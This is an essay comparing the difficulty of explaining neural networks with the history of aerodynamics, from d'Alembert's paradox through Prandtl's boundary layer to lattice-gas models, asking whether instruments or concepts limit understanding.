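# Why neural computation is harder to explain than aerodynamics: measurement tools or conceptual structure

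## The question and what counts as an answer

Aerodynamics is the study of how air moves around solid bodies and of the resulting forces. Physicists know its basic equations, the Navier–Stokes equations, which relate the velocity, pressure and viscosity of a fluid at every point. Engineers seldom have to solve them in full to find out whether a wing will hold up an aeroplane, because a short formula is usually enough. Lift equals half the density of the air, times the square of the speed, times the area of the wing, times the lift coefficient, a number that depends mostly on the wing's shape and the angle at which it meets the air.

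Neural computation is the process by which networks of simple connected units turn inputs into outputs, as when the neurons of a brain recognise a face or an artificial network sorts photographs. Nobody has a formula for it comparable to the lift formula in aerodynamics. For brains, limited measurement is an obvious possible reason, since a human brain has roughly 86 billion neurons and no device records more than a small fraction of them individually. This reason is less plausible for artificial networks, because people wrote their equations and a computer stores every number in them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that observations of such a network are exact, experiments on it repeat perfectly, and a researcher can alter any part of it at any moment, yet understanding "remains elusive". They compare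 this to being a physicist who could measure and move every atom at will.

The question is whether neural computation is harder to explain than aerodynamics mainly because of what people can measure or because of the concepts they have. Neuroscientists have compared brains with flight before. David Marr, for example, likened studying only neurons to trying to understand flight by studying only feathers. The answer matters in practice because better recordings will close the gap if instruments are the bottleneck, but will mostly produce more unexplained observations if concepts are.

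### What a network is

An artificial neural network is a long piece of arithmetic. Its building block, the unit, takes several numbers, multiplies each by a *weight*, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and applies a simple non-linear function to the sum. The result is the unit's *activation*, which becomes an input to other units. After training, the weights stay fixed, while the activations change with each input to the network. One run from input to output is called a forward pass.

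The textbook chapter *Feedforward Neural Networks* has an example small enough to work by hand. Three inputs, x, y and z, each take the value 0 (false) or 1 (true). Two units in the middle compute

h1 = relu(x + y − 1)

h2 = relu(−x + z)

where relu leaves a positive number alone and turns a negative one into 0. A last unit computes

output = sigmoid(−5 + 10·h1 + 10·h2)

where the sigmoid function squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. Take x = 1, y = 1, z = 0. The first unit gets 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 and passes on 1. The second gets −1 + 0 = −1 and passes on 0. The last unit gets −5 + 10 + 0 = 5, and the sigmoid of 5 is about 0.993, close enough to "true". Now change y to 0. Both middle units pass on 0, the last unit gets −5, and the output drops to about 0.007.

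Anyone who tries all eight combinations will find a rule: if x is true, the output copies y, and if x is false, it copies z. The rule and the list of weights both describe the network completely on these inputs. But a person could use the weights to compute every output correctly and never notice the rule.

A training program, rather than a person, sets the weights of a useful network. It starts with random values and adjusts them a little at a time to reduce the error on a large set of examples. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, observe that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and that after training it consists of millions of weights. Some large language models now have hundreds of billions. Practitioners understand the code, but Lillicrap and Kording say that neither they nor anyone they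 know feels able to say how the weights tell a cat from a dog, beyond pointing to the numbers themselves.

The biological neuron inspired the artificial unit but works quite differently. It receives signals at synapses, often thousands of them, which are junctions where one cell typically releases a chemical that raises or lowers the voltage of the next. When the voltage passes a threshold, the neuron fires a spike, a pulse lasting about a millisecond. A cell's spikes are all nearly the same size, so it conveys information through their number and timing, whereas the artificial units described above have no timing. The closest equivalent to a weight is the strength of a synapse, which changes with experience. Other chemicals, such as dopamine, can alter how whole populations of cells respond, and no file lists any of these properties.

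### Four things "understanding" can mean

The first criterion is prediction, but exact prediction alone is weak evidence of understanding, because anyone who has an artificial network's weights can predict exactly what it will do by running it. In *Don't Fear the Bogeyman*, the philosophers Crook and Kästner therefore ask for more. They hold that a person grasps a phenomenon to the extent that they can make rough predictions about it without the exact calculation, answer a broad range of questions about it, and intervene on it or at least describe the interventions. An engineer who knows that doubling a wing's speed quadruples its lift, other things being equal, passes that test without needing a computer.

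Changing a system and getting the result you expected is a separate achievement. If we delete the second middle unit from the small network above, the output will still copy y when x is true and stay false when x is false. Someone who knows the rule can say this at once, but someone with only the weights has to run the damaged network to find out.

Another possible answer is a short description. Lillicrap and Kording take compactness to be necessary for meaningful understanding, at least so far. They illustrate this with noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe), which has 255,168 different games but can be played without ever losing by following three rules. For Go, nobody knows a compact way to state how good a position is, despite centuries of instructional books. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also connect understanding with compression, but they add that shortness is not enough, since a zip file is shorter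 than the original and generally explains nothing.

Finally, an explanation may or may not carry over to new cases. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) defines the *accuracy* of an explanation as the probability it assigns to the data its makers already had, and its *fruitfulness* as the probability it assigns to data they did not have. The small network shows how much the two can differ. Its rule is short, predicts all eight cases, and predicts the effect of deleting a unit, but it fails one step outside the inputs on which it was found. When x = 0, y = 2 and z = 0, the first middle unit gets 0 + 2 − 1 = 1, so the output is 0.993. Under the rule, the output should copy z when x is false, so it should be 0.

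Some neuroscientists prefer to change what they describe. Lindsay's review *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (2020) reports a proposal to describe a network by its architecture, the objective it was trained to meet and its learning rule, and to treat the particular computations as whatever emerges from these. Lillicrap and Kording recommend much the same for brains. Such a description is short and applies to many networks, because the same recipe can build them all. But it explains almost nothing about why one network called one photograph a cat, or what would happen if a given unit were removed. It is also somewhat longer than it looks, because the recipe includes the training data, and Lindsay asks whether an account of vision must always include an entire image collection.

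### Two limits and a third possibility

A *measurement limit* is a failure to explain a system because nobody can observe or alter its relevant quantities precisely enough. Chemists could not say how the atoms in a protein were arranged until X-ray diffraction located them. A *conceptual limit* is a failure to explain a system because nobody has the right variables, units or theory, even though the system's quantities are available. Naturalists before Darwin had many specimens but lacked the theory of natural selection.

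Advances in measurement and advances in concepts can be hard to tell apart. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that the variables that matter in a network, usually called *features*, are generally neither its units nor its weights, and that researchers have to posit and discover them, much as physicists did with subatomic particles. By the definitions above, the success of a program that extracts features from recorded activations counts as conceptual progress, even though the program resembles a measuring instrument. This is because the activations could already be read, and the program supplies a better choice of variables.

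"Missing" is also ambiguous. Crook and Kästner distinguish an explanation that is *not given*, because training produces a network without documenting how it works, from one that is *not simple*. Patient analysis might solve the first problem. On the second, they cite the philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta, who holds that even if someone wrote out a trained network's equations by hand, the result would be far less intelligible than older models because it would have many more terms. Crook and Kästner grant that a single complex model may be hard to grasp, but deny that this stops it from helping people understand the brain. Lillicrap and Kording suspect that no short explanation exists for hard tasks. They say much of what a person knows is arbitrary detail, such as the fact that balloons are made of rubber or foil and are often held by children or clowns. If a network has to store a million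 facts of that kind, any faithful description of it will be long, whatever vocabulary it uses.

A third possibility is that the concepts exist but applying them takes too much computation. Go is again an example. The rules fit on a page, and "who wins from here if both sides play perfectly" has a precise answer. Brute-force search can't find it, because even the reasonably probable games number about 10^1600, by Lillicrap and Kording's estimate. A better board or a sharper definition of winning would not help. Aerodynamics has the same problem, since no present computer can solve the Navier–Stokes equations for every small eddy around an airliner. The study of networks could face a similar one, since testing every combination of 300 units, each either present or deleted, would take 2^300 experiments, a number with 91 digits.

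One way to tell whether the obstacle is measurement or concepts is to study artificial networks, which don't have the measurement limit. If complete access to them quickly produced explanations, measurement would look like the main obstacle in brains as well. If the difficulty persists, there is another obstacle, which could be the concepts or the amount of computation required. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) already take a side by locating the central challenge in complexity rather than opacity.

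If a network resists explanation even under full access, the test shows that measurement is not sufficient. It doesn't show that brains could be explained without better measurement, because measurement and conceptual structure may both limit our understanding of brains. The inference from network to brain also depends on how closely the two resemble each other. Lillicrap and Kording say there can be no doubt that a trained image network is easier to understand than a human brain, because all the information about the network is available. A few lines later they make what seems a safer claim, that real brains might have strong modularity, near-linear behaviour or high noise that would make them easier to understand than the network.

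### Whether the comparison is fair

People ask different questions of aerodynamics and of neural networks. An engineer wants a few totals from a wing, chiefly lift and drag, and doesn't ask why a particular eddy came off the left wingtip at a particular moment. Aerodynamics would have no short answer to that question. But people do ask why a network called a particular photograph a cat or refused a particular request. Simon and colleagues remark that the branches of mechanics that deal with very many interacting parts describe summary statistics rather than individual particles. The proper counterpart of lift would be something like a network's average error over a large set of images, and a failure to explain single outputs is not evidence against a theory of averages.

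That resolves some of the puzzle, but I doubt it resolves most of it if Lillicrap and Kording are right about why averages work so well for a gas.

The atoms of a gas are interchangeable and soon lose any trace of their past, so temperature and pressure can summarize them without losing anything people want to know. A brain cell may differ from every other and keep traces that go back to the animal's birth. Averaging over such cells can discard what the system has learned, which is usually what people wanted to understand.

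### Tools and ideas

The disagreement about instruments and concepts is older than today's neural networks. In *Is Science Mostly Driven by Ideas or by Tools?*, the physicist Dyson (2012) contrasted the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, who held that revolutions come from new ideas, with another historian, Peter Galison, whose history of particle physics starts from the instruments. Dyson leaned towards tools as the main driver. In an earlier book, quoted in Scientific American's *What scientific idea is ready for retirement*, he wrote that a revolution in concepts serves to "explain old things in new ways", while one in tools reveals new things that need explaining. On that account, a better brain recording and a fully visible network both give us more to explain, but don't yet explain it.

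The chemist Ashutosh Jogalekar, commenting on Dyson's essay in Scientific American's *Chemistry and Biology*, suggested that the balance between ideas and tools depends on the subject. Physics has had many Kuhnian revolutions. Chemistry and biology study layered systems that are hard to derive from first principles, and he argued that X-ray diffraction and related tools have outpaced theory in those fields. He described neuroscience as having an enormous number of facts and no general theory, and expected that enough work with tools makes a field ready for an idea to consolidate it.

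His example of a theory still to come was protein folding, the process by which a chain of amino acids takes its shape. In 2021, AlphaFold's developers reported that their trained neural network could predict the shapes of many proteins almost as accurately as experiments determine them. The network did not provide a short theory of folding, and biologists now had to explain the network as well.

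## How aerodynamics was worked out, from 1750 to 1930

For most of the history of aerodynamics, nobody could explain how a wing lifts. Physicists in 1850 had the correct equations of fluid flow but could not calculate the drag on a cannonball. The ideas and data that make the subject look easy today arrived over about 180 years, and at each step one can ask whether progress had been held up by the lack of an instrument or the lack of an idea.

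### A body with no drag

Drag is the force with which a fluid resists a body moving through it. A theory dating back to Newton in the seventeenth century treated drag as the impact of separate particles on the body. In the 1740s mathematicians tried to improve on this by following the fluid as it flows round the body. Their calculations repeatedly gave zero drag for what physicists now call an ideal fluid, which has the same density everywhere and no viscosity, so that neighbouring layers slide past each other without friction.

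In 1766 the French mathematician Jean-Charles Borda gave the version of the argument that is easiest to follow. Suppose a falling weight pulls a body at constant speed through a still, frictionless fluid. The energy the weight loses can't turn into heat, because there is no friction. It can't add to the fluid's motion either, because the pattern of flow travels with the body and its energy stays constant. So the weight loses no energy, which is possible only if it weighs nothing, and the body meets no resistance. Borda concluded that one should not apply conservation of energy to this problem.

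Leonhard Euler came close to deriving zero drag in 1745, according to *Genesis of d'Alembert's paradox and analytical elaboration of the drag problem* (Grimberg, Pauls and Frisch, 2008). He added up the forces along a narrow channel of fluid as it bends round a body, and found that they cancelled if he followed the channel until the fluid had regained its initial speed and direction. He decided that for air and water the sum should stop partway. In 1749 Jean le Rond d'Alembert saw that the pressures on the front and back of a symmetrical body would cancel, but he avoided this result by assuming that the fluid met and left the body at unsymmetrical points. In 1768 he dropped that assumption, called the zero drag a "singular paradox" and left it to later mathematicians.

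The paradox of zero resistance is a fairly pure case of a conceptual limit, because better instruments would not have resolved it. Anyone who had rowed a boat knew that water resists, and measuring the resistance more precisely would not have shown where the reasoning went wrong. Grimberg and colleagues argue that experience got in the way. Euler and Borda distrusted their own arguments because everyone knew that zero resistance was absurd, but they had found something true about an ideal fluid, which does not exist. They did not clearly distinguish an ideal fluid from a real one. The engineer Adhémar Barré de Saint-Venant did so in 1846, when he traced the paradox to the neglect of friction inside the fluid.

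### Equations that nobody could solve

In 1822, Claude-Louis Navier derived equations for fluid motion that include friction. George Stokes derived them independently in 1845, and they are now called the Navier–Stokes equations. They apply Newton's second law to a small parcel of fluid, so its mass times its acceleration equals the force from the surrounding pressure plus the friction from neighbouring parcels.

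The equations are hard to solve because of the acceleration term. A parcel of fluid speeds up or slows down partly because the flow carries it to a place where the speed is different, so the equations contain velocity multiplied by changes in velocity. Physicists therefore can't add two simple solutions to get a third, as they do with many other equations. John Anderson, a historian of aerodynamics, wrote in Physics Today (2005) that nobody had yet found a general solution.

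According to the historian Olivier Darrigol, nearly two centuries passed between the first equations of fluid motion and the laws of resistance for the flows that matter most in practice. In a passage quoted in *Book Review*, an essay on his history *Worlds of Flow*, he attributes the delay to the infinite number of quantities that can vary in a fluid, the multiplication of velocities in the equations, and instability, which often makes the few known exact solutions irrelevant to real flows. According to the same essay, at least five people discovered the Navier–Stokes equations, which failed to catch on each time because it was unclear how much they could explain.

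The theory was right, and people could measure the relevant variables, speed and pressure, at least roughly. But nobody could use the theory to calculate a number for a particular body. This obstacle resembles the one in Go, where the rules are known but the calculation is too long.

Osborne Reynolds, an engineer in Manchester, made progress by observing how water moved. While studying ships' propellers, which sometimes raced and lost thrust, he noticed that air sucked in by a propeller trailed behind it in a long horizontal tail instead of bubbling to the surface. He suspected unseen currents and used dye to reveal them. In experiments published in 1883, he ran a thread of dye through water flowing in glass tubes. The thread stayed straight at low speeds, but above a certain speed it broke up and coloured the water across the tube.

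The speed, the width of the tube and the viscosity affected this change through a single combination, the *Reynolds number*. It equals density times speed times length (here, the tube's width) divided by viscosity, and it measures how strong inertia is compared with friction. The same combination follows from the Navier–Stokes equations, so a mathematician could in principle have found its importance in 1845 without doing an experiment. Reynolds thought that mathematicians had been too proud to look. He wrote that mathematics could be useful "now that we can see what we are about." His dye was a measuring tool, but it helped mainly by suggesting which of the equations' many consequences deserved attention.

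### The Wright brothers and a wrong number

Wilbur and Orville Wright had a more ordinary problem with measurement. In 1900 designers calculated lift by multiplying the area of the wing, the square of the speed, a lift coefficient for the wing's shape and angle, and a pressure coefficient. The pressure coefficient was the force of a one-mile-per-hour wind on a flat plate of one square foot facing it. The brothers took the lift coefficients from a table by Otto Lilienthal, a German glider pioneer, and used the accepted pressure coefficient of 0.005, which others had derived from a 1759 paper on mills by the engineer John Smeaton.

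The Wright brothers calculated that their 1901 glider would lift its own 100 pounds and a 150-pound pilot in a 15-mile-per-hour wind. According to NASA, it could barely lift itself, even at a much steeper angle than planned. It produced about a third of the calculated lift.

Wright (1901), in *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute*, told a fellow engineer how the brothers looked for the mistake. They mounted a curved surface and a flat one on a horizontal bicycle wheel, fixed the wheel to the front of a bicycle, and rode through calm air to see when the two would balance. By Lilienthal's table, the curved surface should have balanced the flat one at an angle of 5 degrees, but it needed 18. They also rechecked their glider calculations and found that the coefficient they had used, 0.005, was wrong. The physicist Samuel Langley, the experimenter Dines and the US Weather Bureau had all obtained values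 about a third lower. Wilbur settled on 0.0033, and NASA's modern calculation gives 0.00327.

The accurate number was already in print, among published values that ran from 0.0027 to 0.005, and the brothers' first achievement was to work out which to trust. Their wind tunnel was more useful for checking the other suspect, Lilienthal's table. In the October letter, Wilbur was "absolutely certain" that the table was seriously wrong. By mid-December, according to *Kitty Hawk in a Box*, the tunnel tests had shown the brothers that it was largely right. Their balances compared each small wing with a flat surface in the same stream of air, so an error in the wind speed affected both and cancelled out. They tried more than 200 shapes and tested 57 thoroughly.

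The new coefficient explains only part of the failure, because it lowers the predicted lift by a third and the measured lift was two thirds below the prediction. Much of the remaining gap probably came from using Lilienthal's table for wings with different proportions from his. Wilbur had already noted in his letter that the ratio of a surface's length to its width changed the results. This was a measurement limit, and better measurement overcame it. The brothers flew a powered aeroplane in December 1903, but they could choose a good wing from their tables without knowing why it was good.

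### Prandtl's thin layer

Eight months later, Ludwig Prandtl, a 29-year-old professor from Hanover, explained drag in a ten-minute talk. Theories that ignored air's viscosity predicted zero drag, as d'Alembert had found, even though that viscosity is so small that ignoring it seems harmless. In *Motion of Fluids with Very Little Viscosity*, Prandtl (1904) proposed that viscosity matters only in a thin layer of fluid next to the body, now called the *boundary layer*.

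His argument starts at the wing's surface, where air sticks to the wing, so its speed relative to the wing is zero. A short distance away, the air moves at nearly full speed. The friction between neighbouring layers of air equals the viscosity multiplied by how quickly the speed changes from one layer to the next. If the speed climbs from zero to 15 metres per second within a few millimetres, that rate of change is so large that even a tiny viscosity produces significant friction.

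The thickness of the layer depends on how far the surface's slowing effect spreads before the air has passed. This effect spreads through a fluid much as heat does, covering a distance of roughly the square root of kinematic viscosity times time. If a wing's *chord*, the distance from its front edge to its rear edge, is 1 m, air moving at 15 m/s passes it in 1/15 of a second. With a kinematic viscosity of 0.000015 m²/s, the effect spreads about √(0.000015 × 1/15) = 0.001 m, or 1 mm, in that time. Prandtl's student Heinrich Blasius solved the equations for a flat plate in 1908. In his solution, the air reaches 99 per cent of full speed, which marks the edge of the layer, at about five times this distance from the surface. The layer is therefore about 5 mm thick at the rear edge, provided the flow stays smooth, or *laminar*.

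The Reynolds number of this wing is 15 × 1/0.000015, or one million. The spreading distance is the chord divided by the square root of the Reynolds number, which here is a thousandth of the chord. If the wing moved a hundred times slower, the distance would be a hundredth of the chord.

Two kinds of drag follow. The first is friction on the surface, which is about 0.36 newtons per metre of *span* (the wing's length from tip to tip) by Blasius's solution, counting both sides. The second arises towards the back of a body, where the air slows down and the pressure rises. Air outside the layer has enough kinetic energy to keep moving into the higher pressure. Air inside the layer has lost some of its energy to friction, so it may stop and even turn back. The layer then leaves the surface, and a wake of slow, swirling air forms behind that point. D'Alembert's cancellation needed high pressure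 on the back of the body to balance the high pressure on the front. The wake keeps the pressure at the back low, so the body has drag.

The layer accounts for Borda's lost energy, which ends up as heat in the layer and as swirling motion in the wake. It also resolves the paradox for fluids of very low viscosity, because a fluid with almost no viscosity can behave quite differently from a fluid with none. If the viscosity falls by a factor of 100, the layer becomes ten times thinner and the friction ten times weaker, but neither disappears, and the layer can still leave the surface in much the same place.

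Prandtl also tested his account by altering the flow. He used a water tank 1.5 m long, in which a paddle wheel drove the current and tiny mineral flakes made it visible. When he put a cylinder in the stream, the water left its surface on both sides and formed vortices behind it. He then cut a slot in the cylinder and sucked a little water in through it, removing the thin layer on one side. If the layer caused the separation, the flow on that side should now follow the surface, and it did, as far as the slot. A workshop of d'Alembert's day could have built nearly all of this apparatus except the camera, but d'Alembert had no reason to try the experiment.

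The boundary-layer idea also made calculation possible. The old mathematics of ideal fluids works outside the layer. Inside it, the equations become simpler and can be solved step by step from the front of the body to the back, instead of for the whole flow at once. But few people outside Germany noticed at first. Horace Lamb's *Hydrodynamics*, a standard British textbook, gave the boundary layer one paragraph in its 1924 edition and a full section only in 1932. According to Physics Today, measurement was part of the reason. Wind tunnels usually gave the total drag, from which friction was hard to separate, and their results were so unreliable before the late 1920s that designers hesitated to depend on them.

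### Lift from circulation

In d'Alembert's ideal flow a body has no lift either, unless air circulates around it. To calculate the *circulation*, one follows a closed path once around the wing, multiplies the length of each short stretch by the speed of the air along it, and adds up the results. The speed counts as negative where the air moves against the direction of the path. Air can circulate in this sense without any particle travelling all the way round the wing.

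For a thin wing, this leads quickly to the lift. Let the oncoming air have speed U and density ρ, and let the chord be c. Suppose the air moves at U + u above the wing and at U − u below it. Going back along the top with the flow gives (U + u)c, and returning along the bottom against the flow gives −(U − u)c. The sum is the circulation:

Γ = 2uc

Bernoulli's principle supplies the pressures. In steady flow without friction, pressure plus half the density times the square of the speed stays constant, so faster air has lower pressure. The pressure below the wing exceeds the pressure above it by

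½ρ(U + u)² − ½ρ(U − u)² = 2ρUu

Multiplying this by the chord gives the lift on each metre of span, 2ρUuc, and since 2uc is the circulation,

lift per metre = ρUΓ

This is the Kutta–Joukowski theorem, named after Martin Kutta and Nikolai Joukowski, who derived it independently in the 1900s. It also holds for thick wings, though the proof is harder.

The theorem gives the lift only if the circulation is known, and an ideal fluid allows any value. Requiring the air to leave the sharp rear edge smoothly, instead of whipping round it from below, fixes the circulation at a single value. For a thin flat wing tilted at a small angle α, in radians, that value is πUcα. At 0.1 radian, a little under 6 degrees, the 1 m wing in a 15 m/s wind has a circulation of 4.7 m²/s. On average, the air passes about 17.4 m/s above the wing and 12.6 m/s below. With an air density of 1.2 kg/m³, the lift is 1.2 × 15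 × 4.7, or about 85 newtons per metre, more than 200 times the friction. The lift formula gives the same answer with a lift coefficient of 2π × 0.1, or 0.63, so the coefficient that the Wrights had to measure could now be calculated.

During the First World War, Prandtl accounted for the ends of real wings. High-pressure air below a wing flows round the tips to the low pressure above, leaving a trail of vortices that make the air at the wing flow slightly downwards. If the example wing is 6 m long and its lift decreases towards the tips in the most favourable way, Prandtl's theory gives a downward tilt of 0.025 radian. The wing then meets the air at an effective angle of only 0.075 radian, and its lift falls from 85 to about 64 newtons per metre. The force also tilts backwards by 0.025 radian, which adds 1.6 newtons of drag per metre. A longer, narrower wing loses less lift, which is one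 reason the proportions of the Wrights' test surfaces had mattered.

### The same wings, judged differently

The circulation theory was available in Britain before most Germans had heard of it. The physicist Lord Rayleigh applied circulation to the flight of a spinning tennis ball in 1877, and the British engineer Frederick Lanchester developed a theory of wings from similar ideas in the 1890s. In *The Enigma of the Aerofoil*, Bloor (2011) asks why British specialists still resisted the theory for more than a decade after their own account of lift had failed.

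Bloor, a sociologist of science, traces the split to training. The leading British experts came from Cambridge mathematical physics and advised the government through the Advisory Committee for Aeronautics, under Rayleigh. They pictured air breaking away from the edges of a wing and leaving a region of dead air behind it. Prandtl's group in Göttingen belonged to the German tradition of technical mechanics, in which mathematicians and engineers worked on the same problems and accepted a good approximation as a respectable result.

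Starr's review of *The Enigma of the Aerofoil* points out that the British had a serious objection to the circulation theory. The theory assumed a fluid without viscosity, and in such a fluid circulation can't begin if there was none at the start. British researchers turned to the Navier–Stokes equations, which include viscosity, but obtained little of use for wings, while the Germans were predicting the pressures on them. Prandtl acknowledged in *Applications of Modern Hydrodynamics to Aeronautics* that one had to neglect friction "unless we wish to do without the mathematical treatment".

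Boundary-layer theory eventually resolved the objection. When a wing starts to move, air begins to flow rapidly around its rear edge, but the boundary layer there separates and rolls up into a vortex that stays behind. This leaves an equal and opposite circulation around the wing. Viscosity is therefore needed to start the circulation, but one can then largely ignore it when calculating lift.

The British and the Germans disagreed about whether a theory with a false assumption at its base could count as an explanation. Hardly anyone in the dispute lacked instruments, and the British knew the concept of circulation. The historian Jed Buchwald commended Bloor's book for treating intellectual and social causes together. Darrigol's account, published six years earlier, puts more weight on the mathematics of fluids and on practical problems that pushed theorists towards workable approximations.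 The two accounts are compatible, because the difficulty of the equations could have slowed everyone, and a difference in training could have slowed one group further.

Meanwhile, as a column on Bloor's book in Flying remarks, manufacturers built tens of thousands of aeroplanes without worrying about why wings lift.

### Whether anyone can explain lift

Specialists hardly disagree about the equations for lift or their solutions, but they dispute how to explain lift in everyday words. Journalists still occasionally report that nobody knows what keeps aeroplanes up. Ed Regis made that case in Scientific American's *No One Can Explain Why Planes Stay in the Air* (2020), though he accepts that the mathematics is hardly in dispute.

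The most popular explanation of lift is that air moves faster over the curved top of a wing, which lowers the pressure there. This is right about the pressure, but people often wrongly add that air parted at the front edge must meet again at the back at the same moment. Nothing requires this, and the air on top arrives well before the air below. A curved top isn't essential either, since aeroplanes can fly upside down. Another explanation is that the wing pushes air down and the air pushes the wing up. This is correct for any shape of wing, but it doesn't explain the low pressure on top.

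Doug McLean, a former Boeing engineer, explains lift through four effects that sustain one another: the air turns downward, it moves faster above the wing, the pressure above is low, and the pressure below is high. The aerodynamicist Mark Drela says that air follows the top of the wing because a partial vacuum would form if it flew straight on. Holger Babinsky of Cambridge objects that the flow sometimes leaves the surface. Anderson thought there was "no simple one-liner answer".

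The circularity in McLean's explanation is reasonable because the pressure and motion of the air change each other at the same time, throughout the flow. Any account that puts one before the other leaves something out. The theory behind these accounts still passes the tests that matter for the comparison with neural networks. Engineers can use it to make rough predictions by hand, work out the effect of a change in angle or speed, and predict how wings that nobody has built will behave. Popular accounts of neural networks have no agreed theory of that kind behind them.

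A persuasive explanation can also do more harm than having no explanation. In 1916 Albert Einstein published a simple account of lift based on an ideal fluid and the pressure changes over a bulge, and he later used it to design a humped wing. The test pilot reported that the aeroplane waddled like "a pregnant duck".

### One success, seen from the end

People pick aerodynamics for the comparison because it succeeded, and knowing the outcome changes how each step looks. Counting more missing ideas than missing instruments in these steps is therefore not enough reason to expect the same of brains. Darrigol gives an example of this hindsight from the theory of water waves. Modern readers wonder why Siméon Denis Poisson struggled with the problem when Joseph Fourier had introduced the method it seems to call for a few years earlier. Poisson had only a bare algebraic form of the method, without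 the physical pictures that later experience with light, sound and water attached to it.

The losing theories were also more reasonable than they look in hindsight. Air does break away and leave a dead region behind a wing that tilts too steeply, much as Rayleigh described, and Prandtl compared his separated layers with the surfaces of discontinuity in that older theory. In 1900 a sensible person could have backed either Rayleigh's theory or its rival. Progress also didn't depend entirely on Prandtl's insight. *Boundary layers, Prandtl's and others* (Faller 2006) claims equal credit for Vagn Ekman, who had described boundary layers in rotating fluids slightly earlier. Anderson replied that the boundary layer was an idea "whose time had come". If so, some of the credit may belong to decades of watching ships, pipes and dyed water, which a simple count of ideas would leave out.

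Research on artificial networks today most closely resembles aerodynamics between 1845 and 1904. Physicists had the full equations but no short account of what followed from them, and when Prandtl found one, he did not have to solve the equations in full. A few decades of failure with complete access to a network would therefore be weak evidence that no short account exists, though it would not be evidence that one does. Prandtl's simplification worked because friction in fast-moving air matters mainly in thin layers and wakes, and networks may not have a similar property. Even for air, the simplification has limits, since the same equations govern turbulence, for which nobody has found a comparably simple account.

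## Why air flow has a short description, and where turbulence escapes it

The Navier–Stokes equations, which Prandtl simplified for wings, already greatly simplify air. A cubic centimetre of air at sea level contains about 25 billion billion molecules, and a full description would give the position and velocity of each. The equations replace these with a few quantities at each point, such as pressure and velocity, and one or two constants for the fluid. Engineers then reduce a whole wing to a lift coefficient. Both steps work because of particular properties of air, and a system without those properties might have no description as short. Turbulence, the irregular swirling that broke up Reynolds's thread of dye, is an example from fluid flow itself.

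### From molecules to a few fields

A molecule of air at sea level travels an average of about 70 nanometres, its *mean free path*, before it hits another one. A wing with a chord of 1 m is about 14 million times longer. A cube of air a hundredth of a millimetre wide falls between these two lengths. The flow round the wing hardly changes from one side of the cube to the other, yet the cube holds about 25 billion molecules. That number varies randomly by only about one part in 160,000, so the cube has a definite density, average velocity and temperature.

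These averages are enough because almost everything else about the molecules settles in less than a billionth of a second, at values that depend only on density, velocity and temperature. Each molecule collides about seven billion times a second, and the collisions constantly rearrange speeds and directions. But they leave the total mass, momentum and energy of the molecules unchanged, so extra momentum in one place can disappear only by moving somewhere else, which is slow. Friction alone would take about 18 hours to even out a difference in velocity across a metre of air. Physicists therefore need to follow only five numbers at each point: density, temperature and the three components of velocity. Pressure follows from density and temperature.

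Molecules also affect each other only at very short range. Apart from gravity, the force on a small cube of air comes from the air that touches it, so the equations involve only the conditions near each point.

Symmetry then limits the number of constants. If friction is proportional to how the velocity changes from place to place, the most general rule has 81 constants, because both quantities have nine components. Air has no built-in direction, which leaves only three. Air that spins like a solid body has no internal friction, which leaves two. If the density is constant, only the viscosity matters. By contrast, engineers need nine constants just to describe the stiffness of wood, because it has a grain.

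At an altitude of 120 km, the mean free path is about 3 metres, so a returning spacecraft meets separate molecules instead of a continuous fluid, and engineers have to simulate the collisions. Newton's theory, which treats drag as a series of separate impacts, fails for a wing at sea level but works fairly well at that height.

### An artificial gas that flows like a real one

If only conservation, short-range interactions and symmetry matter, an invented substance with these properties should flow like air even if it resembles air in no other way. Physicists have tested this with *lattice gases*, computer models of particles hopping on a grid. In *Lattice Gases and Cellular Automata*, Boghosian describes the aim as inventing fictitious small-scale behaviour that gives the right large-scale behaviour after *coarse-graining*, which means replacing many fine details with averages.

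In the 1970s, Hardy, de Pazzis and Pomeau modeled a fluid as particles on a square grid. At each time step, every particle moves one step in one of four directions, and no two particles at the same point may have the same direction. If exactly two particles meet head-on, they leave at right angles to their original paths. Otherwise, particles pass through each other. These rules conserve the number of particles and their momentum, but the fluid behaves differently depending on which way it flows relative to the grid. In Leo Kadanoff and Jack Swift's 1968 square-grid model, sound waves had likewise faded at different rates in different directions.

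In 1986 Uriel Frisch, Brosl Hasslacher and Yves Pomeau modelled a gas as particles moving in six directions on a triangular grid. When two particles meet head-on, both turn 60 degrees in the same direction, left or right at random. When three meet at equal angles, they go back the way they came. At low speeds, the gas's average motion over many grid points and time steps obeys the Navier–Stokes equations in two dimensions. Boghosian and colleagues (2001) give the general condition that the grid must have enough symmetry.

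A short calculation shows why six directions are enough and four are not. Friction and the flow of momentum in such a gas depend on products of four velocity components. For the gas to behave the same in all directions, the fourth powers of the possible velocities' components along a line must add up to the same total whichever way the line points. On the square grid, the total is 1 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 2 for a line along the grid but 4 × 1/4 = 1 for a diagonal line. On the triangular grid, it is 1 + 1 + 4 × 1/16 = 2.25 for a line along the grid and 4 × 9/16 + 0 + 0 = 2.25 for a line halfway between two grid directions.

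Replacing molecules with dots on a grid can still give the right flow, but one extra conservation law can spoil it. With only head-on collisions, the six-direction gas would conserve an extra quantity that has no counterpart in air, so the model includes three-way collisions to remove it. Physicists later found other unwanted conserved quantities in the gas, and when these are present in any amount, the flow no longer solves the Navier–Stokes equations.

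In *Minimal Model Explanations*, Batterman and Rice (2014) argue that the lattice gas, a highly simplified model of a fluid, explains how real fluids behave because physicists can show why its differences from them are irrelevant. They use this example against the common view in philosophy that a model explains a thing by resembling it in the relevant ways. The method they have in mind is *renormalization*, which repeatedly replaces groups of neighbouring parts with averages and tracks which differences survive. Systems that end up with the same description behave alike at large scales despite their different fine-scale details, which is called *universality*.

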